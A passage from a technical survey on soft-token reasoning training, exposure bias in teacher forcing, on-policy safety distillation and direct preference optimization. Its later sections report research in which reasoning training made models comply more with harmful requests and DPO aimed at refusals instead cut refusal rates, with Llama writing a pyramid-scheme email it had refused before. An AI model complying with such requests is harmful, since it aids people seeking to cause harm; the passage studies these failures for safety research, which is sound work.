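| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 38.0 / 34.6 / 43.5 | 82.0 / 72.4 / 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 38.0 / 49.1 / 44.5 | 82.0 / 78.7 / 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.0 / 49.6 / 44.7 | 82.0 / 78.1 / 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 44.4 / 20.2 / 44.7 | 79.8 / 45.4 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 29.0 / 59.0 / 54.7 | 81.0 / 83.6 / 84.4 |

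Across all three tests, soft training had the higher pass@32 in 14 of 15 comparisons. Its greedy pass@1 was higher in all six comparisons after training on GSM8K, but lower in all nine after training on MATH or DeepScaleR. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but where soft training scored lower on MATH-500, the gaps are between four and five points. With sampled reasoning, hard training had the higher pass@1 in 11 of 15 comparisons.

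Soft training's advantage at pass@32 comes largely from preserving what the untrained model could already do. Llama 3B solved 82.0% of MATH-500 within 32 attempts before training, 82.2% after soft training on MATH and 78.7% after hard training. Hard training also made the next-token probabilities much more concentrated, while soft training left them close to the original. This difference probably also explains soft training's weak sampled scores. Hard training rewards a model for doing well with tokens drawn at a temperature of 1, so the model learns to give unhelpful tokens less probability. Soft training never draws a reasoning token, so unhelpful tokens remain likely enough to spoil a single attempt, although the extra variety helps over 32 attempts.

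Hard training on GSM8K lowered Llama 8B's greedy score on MATH-500 from 44.4% to 20.2%, while soft training brought it to 44.7%. Butt and colleagues say soft training improved this model on MATH, but the greedy score barely changed and the clear gain was in pass@32.

### Predictions outside mathematics

They also tested the trained models on three general multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC and MMLU. Accuracy was similar after all three kinds of training, but the loss on the correct answer differed. This loss is the negative log-probability that supervised fine-tuning minimizes.

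On ARC, a set of science questions, Llama 8B's loss per token was 2.82 before training. It rose to 3.13 after hard training on GSM8K and stayed at 2.82 after soft training. Hard training therefore made a typical token of the correct answer about 27% less probable, but accuracy was 81.5% in both cases. Soft training protected Qwen less reliably. Qwen's loss on ARC rose from 4.67 to 5.62 with hard training and to 5.49 with soft training. With fuzzy training, it rose only to 4.74.

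### Training soft and staying soft

Other researchers have trained models on blends and kept the blends at test time. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, objected that noise on an embedding gives a poor training signal. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so many different changes in token probabilities would produce the same shift, and the update can't tell which of them deserves the credit. They instead added Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability, formed the blend with Gumbel-softmax, and used the density of the noisy values $g_i$:

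$$\log p_\theta(g)=\sum_i\Big[-(g_i-\log p_i)-e^{-(g_i-\log p_i)}\Big]$$

Every token probability $p_i$ has its own term, so the reward can adjust each one separately.

Zheng and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@1 was 0.13 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on hard tokens, and average pass@32 was 2.19 points higher. The pass@1 gain is negligible, and the pass@32 gain is modest, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each and solving one more of those raises a model's five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. On science and coding questions, the smallest model's pass@1 was 59.1%, compared with 58.6% for its GRPO counterpart.

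Zheng and colleagues also reported a clear lead over the earlier method, but they compared their results with Butt and colleagues' scores for noisy soft reasoning, which was not that method's best mode. For Llama 3B trained on DeepScaleR, the reported lead in pass@1 is 5.9 points on MATH-500 and 2.1 on GSM8K. Compared with greedy hard reasoning from the same soft-trained model, Zheng and colleagues' method leads by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and trails by 0.3 on GSM8K. Even this comparison is rough, because the two groups used different length limits and Zheng and colleagues averaged 32 noisy runs.

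Their main results don't include soft-trained models run on hard tokens, so they don't show whether training transfers in that direction. In the reverse case, when models trained with ordinary GRPO were run on blends, average pass@1 changed by −1.0, 0.0 and +0.1 points.

Zheng and colleagues' blends were also close to hard tokens. At their setting of τ = 0.1, if two tokens are equally probable and all others have negligible probability, the noise gives one of the two more than 99% of the weight in about 77% of draws. This falls to 48% at τ = 0.25. Training collapsed at that setting, and they think this was because the inputs were too far from the token embeddings the model had been trained on.

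A simpler way to build a blend is to draw several hard tokens and average their embeddings. Jain and Rappazzo (2025), in *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way and reported gains of 5–35% over standard decoding on seven of ten reasoning tasks. Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, draw each token independently, so the log-probability of a blend is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

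Tang and colleagues' models scored higher than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on all six mathematics benchmarks, at both sizes they tried. But much of the benefit for the 7-billion-parameter model didn't require training. Blending only at test time raised its average score from 35.8% to 40.5%, and training added about one more point. These runs were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the hard-token model reached 39.6% when the limit rose to 5,120. Blended reasoning is shorter, so part of its advantage here may be that it finished within the limit. That could be why Butt and colleagues saw no benefit from soft reasoning. They stopped all reasoning at 512 tokens in testing, but their models don't write such long chains.

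*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vocabulary with a smaller set of learned vectors, but only during reasoning. These vectors need not correspond to any mixture of words, so no hard token is an obvious substitute for them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a higher average pass@32 than with SofT-GRPO (86.2% against 85.2%) but a lower pass@1 (57.3% against 61.4%).

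### Why the switch costs so little

One possible explanation is that the models never made much use of the blends. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. At steps where the model produced a real blend, they calculated its next prediction from the blend, from the blend's most probable token alone, and from the second most probable token alone. The blend and the top token led to almost identical predictions, while the second token often led to a completely different one.

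They also blended pairs of tokens with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and tracked the blends through the network's layers. Traces of both tokens grew over the first two or three layers, and then the token weighted 0.6 dominated. Soft thinking therefore tends to follow the same path as greedy decoding. On eight benchmarks, another 32-billion-parameter model averaged 72.1% with soft thinking, 71.6% with greedy decoding and 78.5% with sampling.

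Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that most blends already put nearly all their weight on one token. The average entropy of QwQ-32B's blending weights was 0.18 nats, about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045. To test separately how a network processes a blend, they gave the smaller Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. The trained network's prediction still became confident in the last layers, whereas that of a copy with random weights did not. This effect grew gradually during pretraining.

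This account fits the results of Butt and colleagues well. If a model treats a blend as its top token, noise-free soft reasoning should score about the same as greedy hard reasoning, and it did before and after training. Fuzzy training, whose inputs contained almost no blending, also supports the account because it produced the same high pass@32 and weak sampled pass@1 as soft training. The noise, or the lack of token sampling during training, seems to have mattered more than the blends.

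The explanation isn't proven, though, because the single-path experiments used models that had never trained on soft tokens. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to use the rest of the blend. Zheng and colleagues saw a possible sign of this after training, in blends that gave substantial weight to both "Yeah" and "No". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say the models of Butt and colleagues still need to be tested. Running Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' comparison between the blend and its top token on those models would help show whether the explanation holds after such training.

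Models can learn to depend on continuous inputs. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch to reason in continuous vectors, removing the vectors cut its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Pretrained models fine-tuned to reason the same way lost at most one point. Havrylov and Titov's networks, which lost up to 20% when discrete symbols replaced their blends, had also learned their code from scratch. Easy transfer may therefore depend on starting with a model that already treats its inputs as words, and on training that doesn't change this. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) found that ordinary discrete decoding worked best in most cases after supervised training on partly blended inputs.

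### Refusals and honesty

All the transfer results here concern mathematics, and only the reasoning used blended tokens. Scores depended on the final answer alone, so two very different chains of thought received the same score if they ended in the same number. A behaviour that depends on the wording of the reasoning could change without affecting any of these results.

Under pass@32, a mathematics problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. For safety, a single harmful reply in 32 attempts is a failure to refuse, so the variety that soft training preserves could be a drawback.

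Butt and colleagues didn't measure refusals or honesty, and no known study has measured either in models trained this way. Accuracy on their general benchmarks didn't change with soft or hard training, so their benchmark results are at most weak evidence that soft training would do less than hard training to disturb a model's existing tendency to refuse. Mathematics scores are a poor substitute for a direct test, since *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmless reasoning training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

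Training a model to reason honestly would raise a further problem, because a judge can't read a chain of blends as text. Jain and Rappazzo suggest drawing one token from each blend and rewarding the resulting chain. The judge would then score the sampled tokens while the model continued from the blends, so the sampled chain would be another surrogate output.

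## Training on written text, generating from one's own

Supervised fine-tuning needs no blended tokens. It uses teacher forcing, in which the model receives the written tokens as input, whatever it predicted. This is fast because the model can process a whole reply at once, but it causes exposure bias, since the model trains on prefixes that someone else wrote and then has to continue its own when it generates text. Preference training on fixed pairs of replies also uses teacher forcing.

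### How one slip could spread

The worry is that errors compound. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each token, independently of all other tokens. A slip here is a token that the imitated writer would not have used. The chance of at least one slip in 500 tokens is

$$1-0.999^{500}\approx 0.39$$

Many slips are harmless. For example, a refusal with a clumsy adjective is still a refusal. A slip does lasting damage only if it leaves a prefix that the model continues less well than a normal one, the model then fails to recover, and the errors affect the behaviour that matters.

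If the model never gets back on course, about 107 of the 500 tokens are off course on average, compared with about 5 if it has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. Doubling the reply to 1,000 tokens raises these figures to 368 and 10. In this example, the number of off-course tokens grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply if the model can recover, and faster than that if it can't.

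### Teacher forcing as imitation

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed the problem using imitation learning, which studies how to copy an expert's decisions from examples. They treated an ideal writer of the training text as the expert, or oracle, each prefix as a situation, and each next token as an action. Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation method, trains a learner to choose the expert's action in situations that the expert reached. With a logarithmic loss, its objective is the same as that of teacher forcing, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the weights.

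Let $o$ be the oracle and $h$ a prefix. The model's error at that prefix is

$$\ell(h)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim o(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\log\frac{o(w\mid h)}{p_\theta(w\mid h)}\right]$$

which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities match the oracle's. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error per token on prefixes written by the oracle. The regret $\mathcal R$ is the total error over $T$ tokens when the model and its decoder write the prefixes. Arora and colleagues took over a bound from imitation learning:

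$$T\epsilon\;\le\;\mathcal R\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=500$, the regret could be anywhere from 0.5 to 250. It is at the lower end if the model predicts as well from its own prefixes as from the oracle's. It reaches the upper end when each error spoils every later prediction, so that doubling the length quadruples the total regret.

Neither end of the range is strictly guaranteed for language models. The lower end assumes that a model never predicts better from its own prefixes, and a counterexample appears below. The upper end comes from problems in which the error on one step is at most 1, but the logarithmic error above has no maximum.

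The accumulated-error measure compares the regret up to length $l$ with the error on the oracle's prefixes:

$$\text{AccErr}(l)=\frac{\mathcal R_{\le l}}{\epsilon_{\le l}},\qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{\mathcal R_{\le l}-l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}\times 100$$

If the average error is 0.20 per token on the oracle's prefixes and 0.28 on the model's own, the excess is 40%, and the accumulated error at 100 tokens is 140 instead of 100. Like the transfer gap, this measure keeps the weights and prompts fixed and changes what the model reads. But it measures distance from an ideal writer, so it doesn't show whether a particular behaviour carried over.

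### The GPT-2 experiment

Arora and colleagues tested the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). No ideal writer exists, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the oracle. The model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Its accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, and the excess error grew almost linearly.

| Decoder | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
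|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling, T = 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

Beam search keeps several partial replies at each step and continues the most probable ones. Every row used the same weights, so differences between decoders must come from the text they produced. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness stops the prefixes from drifting far from ordinary text. The quality measures only partly support this, because they count repetition and variety, and random words would score well on both.

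The experiment also shows why perplexity misses the effect. Perplexity, the standard test of a language model, is the exponential of its average loss per token on held-out text. The test gives the model only human prefixes, so perplexity tracks $\epsilon$ and contains no information about what happens after a slip. The logarithm of perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with $\epsilon$ but only 0.40 with regret per token. GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on these articles, yet with greedy decoding it continued one about a naval blockade by repeating the same sentence over and over. The validation loss of supervised fine-tuning has the same limitation. A low loss on written refusals shows that the model predicts them well when given their earlier tokens, but does not show that it will write them.

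The oracle is the weakest part of the experiment. It was trained on ordinary articles, so its predictions after a page of repetition are a doubtful standard of correctness. Its training data also included Wikipedia text missing from the tested model's, so some of the growing error could come from the model drifting away from Wikipedia's style, which teacher forcing may not have caused.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, so the teacher is the oracle and no stand-in is needed. *DistillLens* (2026) uses the measure this way. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that process images and text, on 1,000 held-out examples with replies of more than 100 tokens. The gap between the error on the student's own prefixes and the error on written prefixes widened as replies grew longer. These results support the idea that errors accumulate,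 but like the GPT-2 results, they concern how closely a model imitates text.

### Do models recover?

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that what people call exposure bias is a failure to generalize, not a fault of teacher forcing. Each factor in the probability of a text depends on the real text before it, so a developer who wants to make the whole text more probable has to use real prefixes. With enough capacity, a model trained this way can match the training distribution exactly, and it would then generate correctly too. Schmidt added that people who diagnose exposure bias judge this failure by some standard other than likelihood, which they usually leave unstated. On this view, the proposed cures work as regularization, discouraging a model from fitting its training text too closely.

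He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue both real prefixes and prefixes it had written itself. If errors compound, the continuations of real prefixes should be better, and their advantage should grow with prefix length. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, automatic scores for quality and variety differed by about 1% or less, and the gap did not clearly grow with length. Prefixes of 100 words gave similar results.

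Human raters scored continuations on a scale from 0 to 5. After 60-word prefixes, continuations averaged 3.61 for quality when the prefix was real text and 3.59 when the model had written it. For consistency with the preceding text, they scored 3.93 and 3.80. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the model's own prefixes were worse text to be consistent with.

He and colleagues then scrambled the word order of real prefixes. This had a much larger effect, with intact prefixes scoring 6–10% higher, but the effect shrank as the model wrote more text after the scrambled part, which they called self-recovery. In a separate test, a smaller model learned from "real" text supplied by a large model, and its next-word predictions were at most about 3% further from the truth on its own prefixes than on "real" ones. ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing, mostly predicted better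 from its own prefixes than from real ones. This is the counterexample to the lower end of Arora and colleagues' bound, although ScratchGAN's text was still worse overall than that of teacher-forced models.

The two groups' results differ partly because they measured different things. He et al. generated shorter texts by sampling, whereas Arora et al. found the largest excess with greedy decoding and beam search, though they still found an excess of 39% at T = 1. Arora et al.'s logarithmic error can become very large after a few bad predictions, while the distances He et al. used have a fixed maximum. He et al.'s small model had also learned from the same source that judged it. Each of these differences could make Arora et al.'s figure larger, and running both measures on one model would show how much each contributes.

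*Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2019) treats worse sentence completions after longer prefixes, especially prefixes from unseen text, as a sign of exposure bias. He et al. objected that comparing seen with unseen text measures generalization, since humans wrote both kinds of prefix.

The model in He et al. recovered from scrambled words to fluent English, but fluency isn't enough for alignment. If a model mistakenly starts a harmful reply, the fluent continuation may be the rest of that reply, so the model could recover perfectly by their measures and still fail to refuse. He et al. did not test whether models refuse after an unusual opening.

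Large recent models also do worse after errors. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the earlier ones. The effect persisted even when models received outside feedback or successfully checked the attempts themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models performing long tasks did better when their context included fewer of their own recent turns, and so fewer of their past errors.

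These results concern task accuracy, and teacher forcing may not explain them. In ordinary text, one mistake is a sign that more will follow, so even a model that predicted text perfectly would continue a careless solution carelessly. Training on more of the model's own output would fix this only if the training rewarded correcting mistakes.

### When length stops mattering

The $T^2$ bound is a worst case, and later theory shows when teacher forcing avoids it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that for a deterministic expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

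$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's average total reward minus that of the model trained with the logarithmic loss. On the right, $R$ is the largest total reward a reply can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from, and $n$ is the number of written replies. The length of a reply does not appear, whereas the standard earlier bound included it as an extra factor.

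The proof is based on whole replies rather than tokens. The expert and the model write the same prefix until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a reply is the same whichever of them is writing. A reply with a disagreement loses at most $R$, however early the disagreement comes. Minimizing the logarithmic loss over enough complete replies keeps the chance of any disagreement low. In the earlier example, a constant slip rate makes a slip almost certain in a long enough reply. With enough training replies, the theorem rules this out, so if slips were independent, the rate per token would have to fall as replies got longer.

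The set of available models must include one that behaves exactly like the expert. The model must use the same weights at every position, as transformers do, and the complexity needed to imitate the expert must not grow with length. The total reward must stay within a fixed range. Refusal meets this last condition because each reply earns a single reward of 1 or 0. If every token earns its own reward, $R$ grows with length and so does the bound.

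People don't always write the same reply to the same prompt. When the expert is random in this way, the error falls more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, but it still doesn't depend on length when the total reward is fixed. Under the same assumptions, training that consults the expert about the learner's own prefixes cannot beat teacher forcing in general, though it can in special cases. In one, the expert's first step is too complicated to copy well, and the learner does better by learning to correct its own first step.

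In simulated walking and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found no significant loss in performance from longer episodes, as predicted. In their language test, a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order, but it fell further short as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex model for longer sequences. The trained network's weights also grew larger with sequence length, which is consistent with that explanation.

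The assumption that the model can match the writer exactly is the hardest to meet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no available model can, for example when a weak student imitates a strong teacher. It compares the trained model's error with that of the best available model, measuring error as the squared Hellinger distance from the writer's distribution over whole replies. With the logarithmic loss, the ratio of the two errors can grow at least in proportion to the reply's length. Ignoring constants, if the best model has an error of 0.0001, training could produce one with an error of 0.05 at 500 tokens. The ratio no longer grows with length if some available model is close to the writer by a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence.

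Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the ratio grows at least in proportion to length for every method that adds up a separate loss for each token, including methods that train on the learner's own prefixes. Another estimator avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute. For a simplified class of language models, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When the vocabulary has two tokens, an efficient algorithm can at best divide the ratio by any chosen constant.

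### Mixing in the model's own tokens

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces some written tokens in the prefix with the model's predictions during training. The target stays the same, so the model can learn continuations that don't fit the prefix. If the written text is "She lives in New York" and the model's prediction "Los" replaces "New", the model is still trained to predict "York" after "She lives in Los". Xu and colleagues measured the precision of generated news sentences with a version of BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with real text. Scheduled sampling scored 12.1, below teacher forcing at 15.4.

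The method works better when each input has one right output. In *Mitigating the Exposure Bias in Sentence-Level Grapheme-to-Phoneme (G2P) Transduction*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn written English into phonemes, the sounds of speech. They replaced parts of the written prefixes with the model's predictions, mostly at positions where its loss was high. On passages of four or five sentences, this reduced the accumulated error and, with greedy decoding, lowered the share of wrong phonemes from 24.10% to 21.99%. Choosing the positions at random lowered that share to 22.25%, so most of the gain came from using the model's own predictions, not from choosing where to use them.

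Training on predicted prefixes can also hurt performance. *S²LMR* (2026) introduces a system that finds facts in long documents in several steps. It reports that a version trained on predicted earlier steps performed almost the same as the teacher-forced version at the document length used in training, but got worse faster as documents grew longer.

Fahes and colleagues took a middle course with Soft Teacher Forcing, published in October 2026. The network first reads the written reply and predicts every token. The predicted probabilities at each position give a soft token $e_i^{\text{soft}}$. The network then trains on a mixture of this soft token and the written token's embedding $e_i$:

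$$\bar e_i=\alpha\,e_i^{\text{soft}}+(1-\alpha)\,e_i$$

A random draw sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, usually close to one of the two ends. The deployed model decodes ordinary tokens as before. These are the percentages of correct answers for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five seeds:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 44.7 | 14.4 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Scheduled sampling | 46.4 | 15.0 | 59.8 | 39.5 |
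| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.3 | 16.2 | 61.5 | 42.1 |

Across seven models with one to nine billion parameters, GSM8K scores rose by 2.1 to 4.1 points. Adding plain noise to the embeddings raised them by less than one point, so the content of the blends matters. Training took 42% longer.

It is less clear that the method works by reducing exposure bias. Each soft token comes from a prediction made after a fully written prefix, so it never reflects an error the model made several tokens earlier. When Fahes and colleagues generated the soft tokens one after another, which is closer to real generation, accuracy fell once the chain exceeded a few steps. They tested only mathematics, so the gains don't show how the method would affect refusals.

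### Safety training on the model's own replies

On-policy distillation goes furthest in removing the mismatch. The student writes a complete reply, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position of that reply. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

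Here the student comes first in the divergence, making it a reverse KL divergence. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses this form for safety training because it discourages the student from giving probability to replies that break the policy. Suppose the teacher starts a harmful reply with probability 0.001, the student does so with probability 0.1, and both otherwise refuse. The reverse divergence is 0.37 and the forward one, with the teacher first, is 0.10, so the reverse form penalizes the student's excess compliance much more heavily. *PolicyAlign* also cites exposure bias as a reason to train on the student's own replies.

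*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about aligned behaviour. The goal was to give a student model the robustness of a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. The student was trained either on its own replies or on the teacher's. Training on its own replies brought it closer to the teacher's resistance to attacks and largely preserved its usefulness. Training on the teacher's replies could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training after pretraining would.

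This result is consistent with exposure bias. A safe teacher seldom begins a harmful answer, so its replies contain fewer examples of turning back from one than the student's own replies do. However, the result is about resistance to attacks, and it comes from comparing two differently trained students. Measuring a transfer gap would require scoring the same student's refusals on the teacher's prefixes and on its own prefixes.

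Training on prefixes written by the student creates a mismatch for the teacher, which has to continue text it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls this reversed exposure bias. In reasoning tasks with a four-billion-parameter student and much larger teachers, the teachers' predictions on the student's text moved further from their predictions on their own text as replies got longer.

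The same problem appears in safety training. *EOPSA* (2026) describes a method in which the teacher is the student's own base model with added instructions to refuse. When the student's reply starts badly, the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable later in the reply. The added instructions also change the teacher's style, so part of the training signal reflects wording unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* therefore trains on only selected parts of the reply.

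*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) finds that this kind of self-distillation fails differently in safety training than in reasoning tasks with checkable answers, because safety becomes entangled with how expressive the replies are. The paper therefore first fine-tunes the teacher on a mix of replies guided by written principles and replies chosen to preserve expressiveness. Across 12 benchmarks, its students balanced safety and helpfulness better than students trained with GRPO or ordinary on-policy distillation. Both methods already train on the student's own replies, so something other than removing exposure bias must explain the improvement.

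## Preference training that made models refuse less

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a rater preferred. It needs no separate reward model, and the model generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues used DPO to try to teach two chat models to refuse harmful requests. The training loss fell as intended, but both models refused far less often than before.

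### A loss that sees only two replies

Rearranging the exact solution of the standard RLHF objective gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in reward that the Bradley–Terry model uses. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the probability of the raters' choices gives the DPO loss:

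$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The expression inside σ is the reward margin, and the loss falls whenever this margin grows. It grows if the preferred reply becomes more probable, but also if both replies become less probable and the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

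Suppose β = 0.1 and the model starts out as the reference model. Two very different results of training have the same loss:

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Everything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.585 |
| Result B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.585 |

In both results, the preferred reply is ten times as probable as the rejected one, and the loss depends only on that ratio. In result A, the model mostly emits text that nobody rated. When the choice is limited to the two rated replies, it picks the preferred one 91% of the time, but it emits that reply only 20% of the time. If 91% is used as the surrogate score, the transfer gap is +0.71, up from +0.10 before training. If both rated replies were refusals and all other outputs complied with the request, training would have reduced the refusal rate from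 80% to 22%.

RLHF guards against this in principle, because the reward model scores whatever the current policy samples. If the unrated text were bad and the reward model scored it low, result A would get a low average reward. DPO lacks this safeguard because it never scores that text.

Razin and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred replies while the loss improves. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good replies and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

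### Why the preferred reply can become less probable

A small training step on one pair changes the log-probability of the preferred reply in proportion to

$$\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\|^2-\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big\rangle$$

The first term comes from raising the probability of the preferred reply, and the second from lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the two replies depend on the same features of the network, lowering one also lowers the other. When the second term is larger, the preferred reply becomes less likely.

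Each token has its own vector, and the geometry of these vectors helps explain which words gain probability instead. The network summarizes the text so far in another vector, the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the inner product of the two vectors. When each reply is a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

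In an invented vocabulary, the first coordinate of each token vector stands for negation and the second for mildness. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0.5). Preferring "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction (0, 1), because the negation they share cancels. A step of length 1 leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps "No", but the example shows how a word with the opposite meaning can become more likely.

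Razin and colleagues derived this account by treating hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely, although a real network computes them from shared weights. They then tested the account on real models.

### Preferring "No" over "Never"

The first tests used one-word answers. Each prompt presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on suitable answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO separately on each of ten prompts. They kept only the runs in which the loss never rose.

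| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

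When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with a different meaning. Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long replies, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. Long replies and large datasets are not necessary, since one prompt and one token were enough to cause it. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning.

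The shift to opposite meanings was brief, however. In the OLMo-1B runs that preferred "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 variants of "no" had gained the most. With the other two models, each word of a different meaning was among the three largest gainers in only one or two runs, and only early in training. The falls in the table are the largest between any two steps, so they can start from a peak reached during training. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was on average more probable after 100 steps than at the start. The tests therefore show that DPO can pass through a harmful phase, but not that it usually ends in one.

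### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues next trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests more often. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers took 435 unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt at a sampling temperature of 1, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one reply was a refusal, it became the preferred reply. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

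For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals. In one pair, Llama gave two nearly identical refusals to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme. After training, it wrote the email.

Training made one pass over about 370 pairs, with 32 pairs per update, so there were only about 12 updates. Razin and colleagues then sampled new replies at a temperature of 0.7. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpfulness, so the drops did not come from a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A related loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), had the same effect.

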